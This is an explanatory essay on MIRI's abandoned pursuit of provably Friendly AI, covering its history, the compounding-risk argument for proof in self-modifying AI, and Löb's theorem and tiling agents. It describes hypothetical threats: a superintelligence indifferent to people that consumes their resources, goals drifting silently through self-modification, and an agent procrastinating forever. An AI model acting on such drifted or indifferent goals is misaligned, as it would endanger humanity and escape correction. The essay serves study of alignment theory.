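# Provably Friendly AI: why its pursuit was given up, and whether near-certain AI doom rests on that failure

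## What was provably Friendly AI?

Provably Friendly AI was a research goal of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that he helped found in 2000. "Friendly AI" was his early name for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way as it improves itself. "Provably" meant that its makers would have something close to a mathematical proof of this before they switched it on. Nobody has built such a system. In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort away from the mathematics, and in 2024 it parted with the team that pursued it. Its leaders now expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon.

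Superintelligence here means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and self-modification means an AI changing its own code or building its successor. The mathematician I. J. Good connected the two in 1965. He proposed that machines would one day be clever enough to make themselves cleverer, that each improvement would help them find more, and that they would soon leave human intelligence far behind. He called this the intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argued that it could be sudden. The paper granted that an AI might run out of easy improvements. But it treated software as the bottleneck, so by the time someone wrote the right program, there might already be more than enough computers to run many fast copies of it. The danger it described was that such an AI would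 be indifferent to people, and would have no reason to leave them the energy and materials they need to live if it had other uses for those things.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Most researchers now use this term for what Yudkowsky originally called the Friendly AI problem. A mathematical proof is a chain of steps, each allowed by fixed rules, that leads from stated assumptions to a conclusion. If the assumptions hold, the conclusion holds in every case it covers, including untried cases, where testing can't guarantee a result.

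Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that designers might get strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, including how it rewrites itself, without being able to prove that any particular plan of its would succeed. They did not hope to prove that the future would go well. They compared such an AI to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Nobody can tell from Deep Blue's program that it will win, but inspecting the program might show that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. A guarantee about what an AI is trying to do would still leave open whether that goal is good for people. That depends on the values its makers give it, and the same paper called human values extremely complicated and hard to see by introspection. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a sceptical forum essay about the institute, raised the separate worry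 that the friendliness proof might be wrong and that any AI that actually ran would have to stray far from its mathematical origins.

### An institute founded to hurry AI along

Yudkowsky was twenty when he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as MIRI called itself until 2013. The founders were not worried about AI, and their goal, according to the institute's history in MIRI (2024), was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky reasoned roughly that there was nothing to lose by going fast, because if there are moral truths, a superintelligence will probably discover them, and if there are none, a world in which AI has killed everyone is no worse than the present one.

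Yudkowsky gave up the belief that intelligence brings benevolence slowly and, by his own account, reluctantly. His 2008 essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes his 2001 self as fighting "a rearguard action against the truth", each time conceding a little more probability to the bad outcome and finding new justifications for the plan he already had. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates his reassessment of his 1997 AI proposals to late 2002, and MIRI dates its change of focus to around 2003. These are recollections written years later, and what the institute published at the time shows the change already under way in 2001. By that June, less than a year after the institute was founded, he had finished a treatise on how to design a benevolent AI, which suggests he no longer trusted intelligence to bring benevolence by itself.

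### What *Creating Friendly AI* proposed

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that are at least advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He rejected solutions that depend on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false, since they would work for a while and then fail completely. He also warned designers against assuming they could control the AI by force. Without these options, safety has to come from the AI's own goals.

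Yudkowsky also did not think that a list of rules would be enough. He imagined a planet with a bitter political conflict between the Dexters, who want everyone to drive on the right, and the Sinisters, who want everyone to drive on the left. Both want fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would adopt that shared goal and then find out which side is in fact safer. Yudkowsky went further and described a "truly perfect" Friendly AI, which would do the right thing even if every one of its programmers had defined the right thing wrongly.

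A familiar objection to such schemes is that an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might turn the whole solar system into computing equipment to do it, exterminating humanity on the way. Yudkowsky replied that this story frightens people only because they all recognise the behaviour as unfriendly. People already have the knowledge needed to make that judgement. If an AI could be made to understand that knowledge fully, he suggested, designers might not need to compromise at all.

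The treatise proposes ways to design and teach a Friendly AI, but none of them is a proof. They include injunctions, layered detection of mistakes, affirmations by the programmers, a "flight recorder" in the hardware, and methods of teaching the AI what Friendliness is. The closest thing to a proof is an ideal that Yudkowsky describes before he turns to trade-offs. He writes that perfect software is software whose designers definitely know it to be perfectly reliable, for reasons they can easily explain to a non-programmer, and that a perfect Friendly AI "creates zero risk". In the same passage he also wishes for a program that fits in four kilobytes of memory and has a telepathic user interface, so he is describing an ideal rather than a research plan.

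The demand for proof thus became part of Friendly AI some time after the idea was first proposed. By 2009, a public page listing the institute's accomplishments mentioned problems to solve before anyone could create "provably human-friendly powerful artificial intelligence". The argument for requiring proof, which has its own section, concerns what happens when an AI rewrites itself many times.

### Who was to build it

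For most of its first decade, the institute intended to build a Friendly AI, according to its tax filings, which are quoted in Timelines' wiki page *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. From 2000 to 2006, its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007, this became to "develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning an AI with abilities about as broad as a human's, and to foster a community of researchers around the subject. In 2010, the institute narrowed its purpose to "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI.

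A line on a tax form is weak evidence of a plan, but the institute also took small steps to carry it out. In 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI, and in 2003 it cancelled the project. That spring Yudkowsky was telling supporters that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers". In 2008 the institute gave a grant towards OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI led by Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research, but it later dropped that too. The sums were modest. A fundraiser over the winter of 2005 to 2006, in which the investor Peter Thiel matched donations, had a ceiling of $100,000.

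By 2013 MIRI's two leaders, Yudkowsky and the executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, disagreed about the ambition to build Friendly AI themselves. That year's mission statement puts research, public awareness and advice first, and ends with the aim to "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser called this wording a compromise in MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013). Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or "a functional equivalent", building Friendly AI. Muehlhauser hoped that this would not be necessary, and noted that few people gave a nonprofit research group much chance of being first. He kept the option open because he feared that the world's elites would not take the problem seriously until AI was only a few decades off, leaving too little time to develop the mathematics.

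Yudkowsky stated the aim most plainly at a meeting on 27 October 2013. He and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had explained the year before why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Also present were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a post-doctoral biophysicist there and now head of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements along with a transcript. In the transcript, Yudkowsky began by saying that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness, "so our mission: just go do it". He had little hope of approaching some unknown AI project thirty years later with a set of results that would make its machine safe. The builder need not be "in MIRI's basement", he said, but it would have to be a project that had worked with extreme concern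 for safety from the start. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript before publication, so the exact words deserve less weight than the position, which Yudkowsky expressed in several ways that day.

Muehlhauser also said at the meeting that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", with an architecture very different from one that designers would choose if they thought about safety from the beginning. So MIRI's leaders already suspected in 2013 that the first powerful AI would not be the kind their theory described. The theory was for a machine deliberately designed to be safe, and its practical value depended on someone, at MIRI or elsewhere, designing one in time.

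### The turn to mathematics

The institute had changed a great deal in the months before that meeting. It took its present name in January 2013. It had also spun off its training courses in rational thinking and handed its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to another organisation. In April it announced, in MIRI (2013), that it would do less public outreach and shift its research to "Friendly AI math research". Muehlhauser told supporters that the transition fulfilled a roughly decade-old goal.

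The April plan divided the open questions into "philosophy problems" and "math problems". Philosophy problems were those that nobody yet knew how to state crisply. Its example was how to extrapolate human values, or work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Math problems were stated clearly enough for a mathematician to pick up. One was the obstacle that Löb's theorem, a result in logic, poses for a self-modifying system that tries to trust its own reasoning. MIRI hoped that all the philosophy problems would in time become math problems, as Claude Shannon had made happen for information and Andrey Kolmogorov for complexity.

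MIRI gave practical reasons for choosing mathematics. Good philosophical work was difficult to buy, while a mathematician could take an interest in a well-posed problem without sharing any of MIRI's views about the future. MIRI did not say that it chose the mathematical problems because they were the hard part, or the most urgent. Early results encouraged it. A first workshop in November 2012, with four participants, produced a new probabilistic logic, and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers read and commented on the draft within hours of MIRI posting it. Further workshops would cost only about $5,000 each. The choice was sensible for a small institute, but it meant that MIRI worked first on keeping an AI's goals stable and put off the other half of Friendly AI, deciding what those goals should be. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later funded MIRI, described the resulting "Agent Foundations"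 agenda as highly theoretical.

### Near-certain doom

Near-certain doom is the view that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost surely cause human extinction. This is much stronger than the claim that AI carries some risk of extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind endorsed that milder claim in 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The near-certain view applies only if people go ahead and build superintelligence this way.

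The best-known holders of this view are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI from 2015 to 2023 and then became its president. MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, written by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took much the same position. MIRI thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and expected that rushing ahead would very likely cause it. This was mainly because humanity's technical understanding of how to align a smarter-than-human system fell vastly short of what the job was likely to require, and MIRI counted its own research among the efforts that had made little progress. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median guess was that general AI would arrive in nine years. MIRI therefore turned to campaigning for an international halt. Opinion inside the institute varied, and a reply in the discussion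 beneath the update mentions colleagues much more optimistic than Soares.

MIRI thus expected at first to build a safe superintelligence and, after its own research failed, came to expect that nobody would. Did the search for provable friendliness fail for reasons that would also defeat every other way of making a superintelligence safe, or for reasons specific to that search? If MIRI had never attempted it, how much of the case for near-certain doom would remain?

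## Why was proof thought necessary for an AI that rewrites itself?

Proof was meant to address one specific worry, that an AI with good goals might lose them by accident while improving itself. Yudkowsky (2008) set out the basis of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter drafted in 2006. He made the rest of the argument piecemeal, mostly in debates with critics on internet forums in 2012 and 2013.

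In the chapter, Yudkowsky answered people who often told him that Friendly AI was impossible because a sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraint its makers had put there. He replied that being able to change one's goals is no reason to change them. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. Yudkowsky and colleagues told the same story about Gandhi in a 2010 paper, and said that most goals should be stable in this way if the AI can correctly predict what its changes will do to it. An AI that predicts wrongly might change its goals by mistake.

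Such a mistake would be hard to undo. If an AI rewrote the code that represents its goals to make it run faster, and the new version handled a few cases differently, the AI would judge every further change by the altered goals. It would refuse to change them back for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Yudkowsky and colleagues contrasted this with ordinary failure, where an AI whose tactic fails can correct its picture of the world and try something else. An AI rewriting itself might have to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a single catastrophe.

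### The computer chip

Yudkowsky took his model for avoiding such mistakes from chip makers. A company cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so its engineers use formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a design satisfies a precisely written requirement. When he was writing, neither people nor computers could produce such a proof alone. A person reading through ten billion steps would miss an error somewhere, and a theorem-proving program would have too many possible steps to try. So a human engineer chooses the next intermediate result to prove, a complicated program finds a formal proof of it, and a simple program checks every step.

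The chip makers' method appealed to Yudkowsky because informal reasoning gets weaker with every step, while a formal proof, he wrote, is just as reliable with ten billion steps as with ten. He had been more careful in 2005, in a mailing list passage that MIRI later reprinted. There he said that proof is not certain, since for all anyone knows the axioms (the starting assumptions) might be inconsistent. But if they are consistent, a long proof has no more ways to go wrong than a short one.

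He suggested in the chapter that a true AI might change its own code by inventing large designs as a human mathematician does and checking them as a machine does. This was "one way" an AI might stay knowably stable in its goals through a large number of changes. He did not work the idea out, and referred readers to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a related one. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

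A theorem published by Rice in 1953 rules out any general method for predicting what an arbitrary program computes, even whether it multiplies numbers correctly. It does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Yudkowsky, who brought up the theorem himself, pointed out that engineers still build chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they can understand. The makers of a Friendly AI would likewise have to find one design about which they could prove something, and could ignore the rest.

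The analogy has another weakness. A chip maker can write down the requirement because everyone agrees what multiplication is. The chip also stays the same after the engineers finish their proof, whereas the AI would have to keep producing new proofs about itself, with nobody choosing the intermediate results for it.

The chapter presented proof as one way to aim at a Friendly AI. By December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote in a post that the only way he could see to aim precisely enough was to build a mind whose changes to itself were "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic". The chapter gives no reason for this stronger claim, but he later explained to critics that risk accumulates when it is repeated.

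### How small risks add up

The clearest short statement of the argument is in Yudkowsky's 2013 forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a technical paper he had written with Marcello Herreshoff. He wrote that proof was meant to ensure that no significant part of the total chance of catastrophe arises independently at each self-modification, rather than to provide a feeling of absolute safety. Such a risk is a fresh chance of failure at every change, even if all the earlier changes went well.

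If each change carries the same chance *p* of ruining the AI's goals, the goals survive *N* changes with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. For small *p* this is very nearly e^(−*Np*), so the chance of survival depends almost entirely on *Np*, the expected number of ruinous changes. In a forum debate, Yudkowsky spoke of a billion modifications. The risks below are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

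| Risk at each change | Ruinous changes to expect in a billion | Chance that the goals survive them all |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | Effectively none |
| One in a billion | 1 | About 37% |
| One in a trillion | 0.001 | About 99.9% |
| None, but a single 1% risk that the axioms are wrong | Does not apply | 99% |

A one-in-a-million failure rate would be excellent in most kinds of engineering. But if an AI ran that risk of losing its goals each time it rewrote itself, it would have an even chance of losing them within about 700,000 changes, and would almost certainly lose them within a billion. To keep the total risk at 1% over a billion changes, the risk per change must be about one in a hundred billion.

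The last row of the table shows what Yudkowsky wanted from proof. He wrote that a mathematical proof is as strong as its axioms, and that if the axioms are true, there is no significant chance of a new failure at each step. An AI that accepted only proven changes would therefore face its main risk once, at the start. If there is a 1% chance that its axioms are false, it has a 99% chance of keeping its goals whether it makes a thousand changes or a billion.

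Testing cannot easily do this. By a standard statistical rule, being 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a trillion cases takes about three trillion trials without a failure, and that is for one change out of the billion. Yudkowsky's example of an unsuitable method was an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a change if it raises the average score on a set of test problems. The average can rise while some rare case becomes disastrous. He thought such methods unsuitable only for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to code that affects how the AI represents or interprets its goals. Even for these, he wrote that something like proof "may be appropriate" for certain changes at some stages of development.

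He also relied on the fact that an AI's early changes to itself take place inside a chip, where the same instruction gives the same result practically every time. Proof is much less useful outside the chip, where the AI has to deal with a world it knows only imperfectly.

### When the risks do not add up

The arithmetic is correct, but it leads to near-certain failure only if the risk stays about the same from one change to the next. If the first change carries a 1% risk and the risk halves with each later change, the total risk never passes 2%, however many changes the AI makes. A slower decline also helps. If the risk is 1% at the first change, a half of 1% at the second, a third of 1% at the third and so on, the chance of failure after a billion changes is about 19%. The AI would need about 10^30 changes to reach even odds of failure.

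There is some reason to expect the risk to decline with successive rewrites. An AI that is getting more intelligent should get better at noticing its own mistakes, and the riskiest changes would be the earliest ones, which its human makers are best able to examine. But each version may be larger and stranger than the last, and the changes may reach deeper into the code that holds its goals. In his short forum statements, Yudkowsky does not settle which effect would be stronger. He assumes that some risk would recur unless the designers had found a way to remove it.

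The risks must also be independent of one another. Suppose designers have a method for checking changes and think it equally likely that the method never fails or that it is worthless. The goals then have a 50% chance of surviving a billion changes, the same as their chance of surviving the first few, because the designers' doubt is about a single fact. Much ordinary doubt about a safety method is like this. Yudkowsky complained that his opponents, who were content with rougher safety methods, confused this kind of doubt with a separate risk at each change. They would give a method a 40% chance of working when, in his view, it carried a new risk of failure at every change and so had almost no chance. Whether that is true of a given method depends on how the method works.

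The number of changes matters just as much. A hundred changes with a risk of one in ten thousand each add up to only about 1%. The 2010 paper used the figure of a million changes, and Yudkowsky used a billion in debate, but no one could know how many an actual AI would need or whether its improvement would divide neatly into separate changes. A commenter on the 2013 post raised a version of this objection, asking why the model in Yudkowsky's paper should be more relevant than the Chinese economy, which the commenter called in a sense a powerful process that improves itself, or a chess program that adjusts its own evaluation of positions. Yudkowsky answered that he would also be interested in a paper on an economy that built another while keeping its basic prices fixed, and that the work had to start somewhere. His answer defends the research as a starting point but gives no reason to think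 that a real AI would resemble the model.

The argument also assumes that a ruinous change is final, but error correction can make such changes reversible. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million risk of being ruinous, and 999 out of every 1,000 ruinous changes are caught and reversed before the next change. The risk per change falls to one in a billion, and the chance of surviving a billion changes rises from almost zero to 37%. If only one ruinous change in a million is missed, that chance rises to 99.9%. One simple method is to keep three copies of the system and restore any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million risk, two go wrong at the same change about three times in a trillion, so the goals survive a billion changes with a probability of about 99.7%.

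These figures depend on the copies failing for unrelated reasons. That is plausible for random faults, such as a stray particle flipping a bit in one computer's memory, but not for errors of judgement, because three identical AIs that assess a proposed change by the same reasoning will all approve it if one does. Proof guards against a badly reasoned change, but it assumes that the hardware works as the proof describes, so it does not protect against the flipped bit. A careful designer would therefore want both proof and redundant copies.

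Errors of judgement need a corrector that works differently from the AI and stays sound while the AI changes. One option is a fixed checker, a small program that nobody may alter and that must approve every change, like the chip makers' simple step-checker. But a fixed checker can still leave some risk at every change. If its tests miss one ruinous change in a thousand, the risk at each change is a thousand times smaller, but it still adds up over many changes. To remove the risk altogether, the checker must never approve a ruinous change, provided it was built correctly. A program that checks proofs meets this requirement, which is why Yudkowsky's argument leads to proof and not just to caution.

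Another commenter on the 2013 post proposed keeping more than the checker fixed. The AI's methods of thinking and deciding would never change, its goal would be part of the fixed code, and it would learn only by adding to a store of beliefs. But, as the commenter noted, a goal makes sense only together with certain beliefs, and the beliefs change. If an AI has a fixed instruction to protect people but its beliefs about what counts as a person change, its goal has in effect changed too. Others in the discussion disagreed about whether an AI that merely learns is modifying itself in any sense that matters.

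The argument for proof at every change covers only AIs that rewrite themselves, and Yudkowsky did not claim that every possible AI must do so. In 2012, Karnofsky of GiveWell suggested that an AI could simply give advice, as a map program does. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely but not impossible that people could build a smarter-than-human adviser that never improved itself, which would avoid the problems of self-modification. He added that its designers would still have to define good advice exactly, and he had separate reasons for thinking that AIs that don't rewrite themselves are dangerous.

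### What the word "provable" meant

MIRI's staff wanted enough assurance that an AI would stay friendly to justify going past a point of no return. They told critics on the forums that they never expected a definite proof of this. Critics often mistakenly thought MIRI was promising to prove, before switching its AI on, that the AI would be good for humanity. Stating such a theorem would require a formal description of everything the AI might affect, including people.

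MIRI sought a way for the AI itself to prove, before making a change, that the change would preserve its goals. The argument about repeated risk is an argument for this kind of proof. In 2005 Yudkowsky was already hoping for "provably correct rewrites", modeled on provably correct chips. That was years before the later quarrels, so MIRI did not invent this more modest aim to escape criticism. Still, the critics' mistake was easy to make, because in October 2008 Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase.

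Such proofs would not show whether the goals are the right ones, since an AI could pass a bad goal down intact through a billion versions. Yudkowsky's chapter had distinguished technical failure, in which the code does not do what its makers think, from philosophical failure, in which the makers have built the wrong thing and it would help nobody even if it worked as intended. Proof can protect against technical failure. But to prove that a goal is right, someone would need a second formal statement of what people value to compare it with, and would then have to ask whether that statement was right, so at some point people have to judge for themselves.

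MIRI published these limits in October 2013, in a post titled *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. Its examples came from cryptography, where designers had been calling systems "provably secure" since 1979, when Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could undo his method of encryption only by finding the factors of a very large number. Rabin's proof rested on the assumption that finding such factors is hard, which nobody has proved. Ronald Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of another system, RSA, by studying the error messages it sent back after failed attacks. Others have broken systems by measuring the power a computer draws or the radiation it gives off while it runs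 the code.

In these cases the systems could fail even if the proofs were valid, because the requirement did not cover everything an attacker could do. A proof can also contain a mistake that nobody notices. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new type of digital signature with a four-page proof of its security, and in 2009 Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. This example counts less against Yudkowsky's plan than the others do, because a machine checker of the kind that chip makers use is meant to catch errors in a proof but does not help when the requirement leaves something out.

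So the single risk at the start might be well above 1%. If there were a 30% chance that the requirement left out something vital, perfect proofs at every later change would still leave only a 70% chance of a good result. MIRI thought the requirement would be much harder to write for friendliness than for security, because it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. Its staff had by then started to avoid phrases such as "provably Friendly".

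Even so, MIRI still insisted on proof. It wrote in the same post that a system proven correct might work, and that "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The second claim is stronger than the argument supports. It would follow only if the risk at each change could not shrink and if nothing short of proof could hold that risk near one in a billion or lower, and neither the post nor Yudkowsky's statements established either point. A footnote also narrowed the demand. MIRI did not expect to verify a whole AI, and suggested that perhaps only the top layer of control would be suited to proof. Most of the AI would then be no more certain than any other software.

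By 2013 Yudkowsky was also defending the mathematics on a ground that did not depend on a real AI ever proving anything. He admitted that the AI in his technical paper was very far from a realistic one, and compared it to a program that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Describing such a program is very far from building Deep Blue, he wrote, but it would still be useful progress. Someone who cannot describe it must be confused about chess. Likewise, he argued, someone who cannot say how an idealised AI could safely rewrite itself is far from building a real one that does. He said he could not be certain the comparison held.

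Even the idealised problem turned out to be hard. To prove that a change preserves its goals, an AI must be able to rely on the proofs its rewritten self will make. Löb's theorem makes this difficult, because it implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that even its own proofs are reliable.

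## Why can't a reasoner simply prove that its successor is safe?

The obstacle is a theorem about formal systems that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for proving further statements from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which is used to reason about whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

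Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to give every statement and proof a number, so that "this system proves X" becomes a claim about numbers. Peano arithmetic, and any system that contains it, can therefore express claims about its own proofs.

If such a system is consistent, it cannot prove, for every statement X, that if it proves X then X is true. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a system T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T already proves X. Let X be the false statement that 0 equals 1. If T proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true", T would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system can prove that its proofs are reliable only for statements it already proves, where the assurance adds nothing.

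The theorem has a short proof. Gödel's numbering lets us write a self-referential sentence S that amounts to "if T proves S, then X is true". Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X is true".

1. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, because checking a proof is a calculation that T can repeat.
2. S together with the fact that T proves S gives X. So if T proves S, T proves X.
3. T can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself. Adding the starting assumption, T proves "if T proves S, then X is true".
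4. That sentence is S. So T proves S.
5. By step 2, T proves X.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI in their 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their model agent has a goal and a formal system T, and it takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action achieves the goal. Building a successor is an action, so it needs such a proof too. A tiling agent approves successors with the same decision pattern and goals as itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

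Suppose the goal is that a greenhouse never freezes, and the agent is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same system T. The agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because the point of building a cleverer successor is that it will find actions its builder did not think of. The agent has to base its trust on general facts about how the successor decides. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this a requirement on any solution and named it the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

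The agent does know that its successor will take an action only if T proves that the action keeps the greenhouse from freezing. To conclude that the action really will do so, the agent needs to know that whenever T proves this about an action the successor might take, it is true. Since the agent reasons in T, T has to prove that its own proofs about these actions are correct. But by Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every such action keeps the greenhouse from freezing, even smashing the glass in January. So either T cannot prove this and the agent must refuse to build a successor just like itself, or T can prove it and the agent will approve any action. This dilemma is called the Löbian obstacle.

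### Three agents and a shrinking stock of trust

The theorem allows a system to affirm that a weaker one is sound. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic together with the relevant facts about greenhouses. Let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, and let T2 be T1 plus axioms stating that whatever T1 proves is true. If T0 is sound, so are T1 and T2. Now consider three agents with the same goal and rule for acting.

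| Agent | Its system | Whose proofs it can prove reliable | Successor of its own kind that it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | T2 | T1 and T0 | One that uses T1 or T0 |
| B | T1 | T0 | One that uses T0 |
| C | T0 | None | None |

Agent A can approve B. It knows that B will act only on a proof in T1, and T2 has the axiom that whatever T1 proves is true, so whatever B does will keep the greenhouse from freezing. This covers B's decision to build C, so A does not have to examine C. B then approves C by the same argument one level down.

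C can still run the greenhouse. It can light the heater, because T0 proves directly that this helps, and it can install a plain thermostat, because it can work out everything a thermostat will ever do. But it cannot build a fourth agent that uses T0, because T0 would have to prove that its own proofs are sound, so the chain of trust ends after two handovers.

Starting at a higher level allows more handovers, but still only a finite number. An agent with T100 can hand over a hundred times. A system that affirms every one of T0, T1, T2 and so on is stronger than all of them, but its successor has to use a particular one, say T5000, which allows only 5,000 more handovers. The agent also uses up levels just by continuing to run if it has to justify that by the same rule as building a successor, because tomorrow it will act on proofs it has not yet found.

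This might be tolerable in practice. A designer could start a trillion levels up, and even at the bottom, Peano arithmetic is strong enough for nearly all ordinary calculation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were more troubled by the implications for the theory. A self-improving AI ought to be able to build a successor that reasons at least as well as it does, so a theory of rational agents that forbids this is probably missing something.

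### Endless chains and the button nobody presses

The paper gives technical ways to avoid the descent, each with a drawback. One is an endless chain of systems in which each has axioms saying that the next is sound. The chain would be contradictory if these axioms were unconditional, so they apply only if the system's number in the chain does not encode a proof that standard set theory contradicts itself. Each system can check its number with a finite calculation, and if set theory is consistent, the check will never find such a proof. Every agent can then approve a successor that uses the next system, and this can continue forever.

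The drawback is that these systems prove some false things. None of them can rule out that set theory is contradictory and that the chain therefore stops somewhere very far along. Their proofs that something will eventually happen are unreliable, but their proofs that something will never happen are still reliable, so such an agent could look after the greenhouse.

Yudkowsky isolated this failure in a short 2013 note as the procrastination paradox. An agent must ensure that someone eventually presses a button. Each day it waits if it can prove that a later version of itself will press the button, and otherwise it presses. On Monday it reasons that its Tuesday successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Because it accepts whatever its successor's system proves, it concludes that someone will press the button in either case, and it waits. Every later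 version reasons the same way, so each has a proof that someone will press the button, but nobody ever presses it.

An agent with too little confidence in its successors cannot build any, but this kind of unlimited confidence allows an agent to put off its task for ever. The paper's other approach tries to avoid both problems. It adds a symbol κ (kappa) to the system, which stands for an unspecified whole number. Under the new axioms, if κ is greater than zero and the system proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

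The agent now acts only if it can prove that the greenhouse will not freeze for the next κ days. A successor that takes over tomorrow with the same system will act only if it can prove that the greenhouse is safe for κ days from then. The new axioms let today's agent conclude from such a proof that the greenhouse will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. The agent can check today directly, which brings the total to the κ days it had to prove. It can therefore approve a successor with the same system, and that successor can do the same in turn.

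The axioms hold whatever number κ is, because they claim nothing if κ is zero, and if they hold for one number they hold for the next. People looking at the agent from outside can therefore conclude that the greenhouse is safe for any number of days. But the agent can never prove that κ is greater than zero, so as far as it can tell, the guarantee may cover no days at all. This protects it from procrastination, because it cannot prove that someone will press the button within κ days and so presses it at once. A forum discussion of the device, *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, points out that such an agent can always tile but never discovers anything about κ. The abstract of the 2013 paper claimed only to have avoided the obstacle by technical methods and to have partly addressed the underlying puzzles of rational coherence.

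### Trust measured in probabilities

Löb's theorem is about proof, but a real AI would mostly reason with probabilities. Before that paper appeared, MIRI's first workshop had looked for a way for a probabilistic reasoner to make claims about its own beliefs. The obstacle was Alfred Tarski's theorem that no consistent system of this kind can define truth for its own language, because it could then state "this sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced what it called a loophole in Tarski's theorem, found by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász.

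They replaced truth with a function P that gives every sentence a probability, in a language that can also refer to P itself. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, their reflection principle requires:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The corner marks mean that the language refers to the sentence φ by its number. Under the principle, if P gives φ a probability strictly between 0.6 and 0.7, then P gives probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability lies strictly between 0.6 and 0.7. Christiano and his colleagues proved that for any consistent set of axioms there is a coherent P that gives every axiom probability 1 and satisfies the principle.

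Because the inequalities are strict, P can be certain of its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but not exactly. Consider the sentence "P gives this sentence a probability below one half". If P gave it less than one half, P would be certain of that, and would have to give the sentence probability 1. If P gave it more than one half, P would have to give it probability 0. Both cases are contradictions, so P gives it exactly one half. P is then certain that the value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but gives even odds on whether it is below 0.5.

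That small gap still breaks the simplest form of self-trust, which says that any sentence to which P assigns a probability of at least one half is at least half likely to be true. If P assigns the sentence at least one half, the sentence is certainly false. The proof also shows that P exists but gives no way to compute it. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher in this circle, observed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles.

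The tiling paper offered only what is described in its abstract as "a very crude extension" to such agents. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky wrote that the paper did not even partly solve the tiling problem for agents that use probabilities or have limited computing power.

A proof stays valid however many axioms one adds, so a logical agent can take suggestions from any source, however untrustworthy, as long as it checks the proofs. New evidence can overturn a probabilistic conclusion, so an agent that reasons with probabilities can be misled even if it checks every piece of evidence. If someone shows it ten trials in which a drug worked and leaves out ninety in which it did not, every result it sees is correct, but its estimate is wrong.

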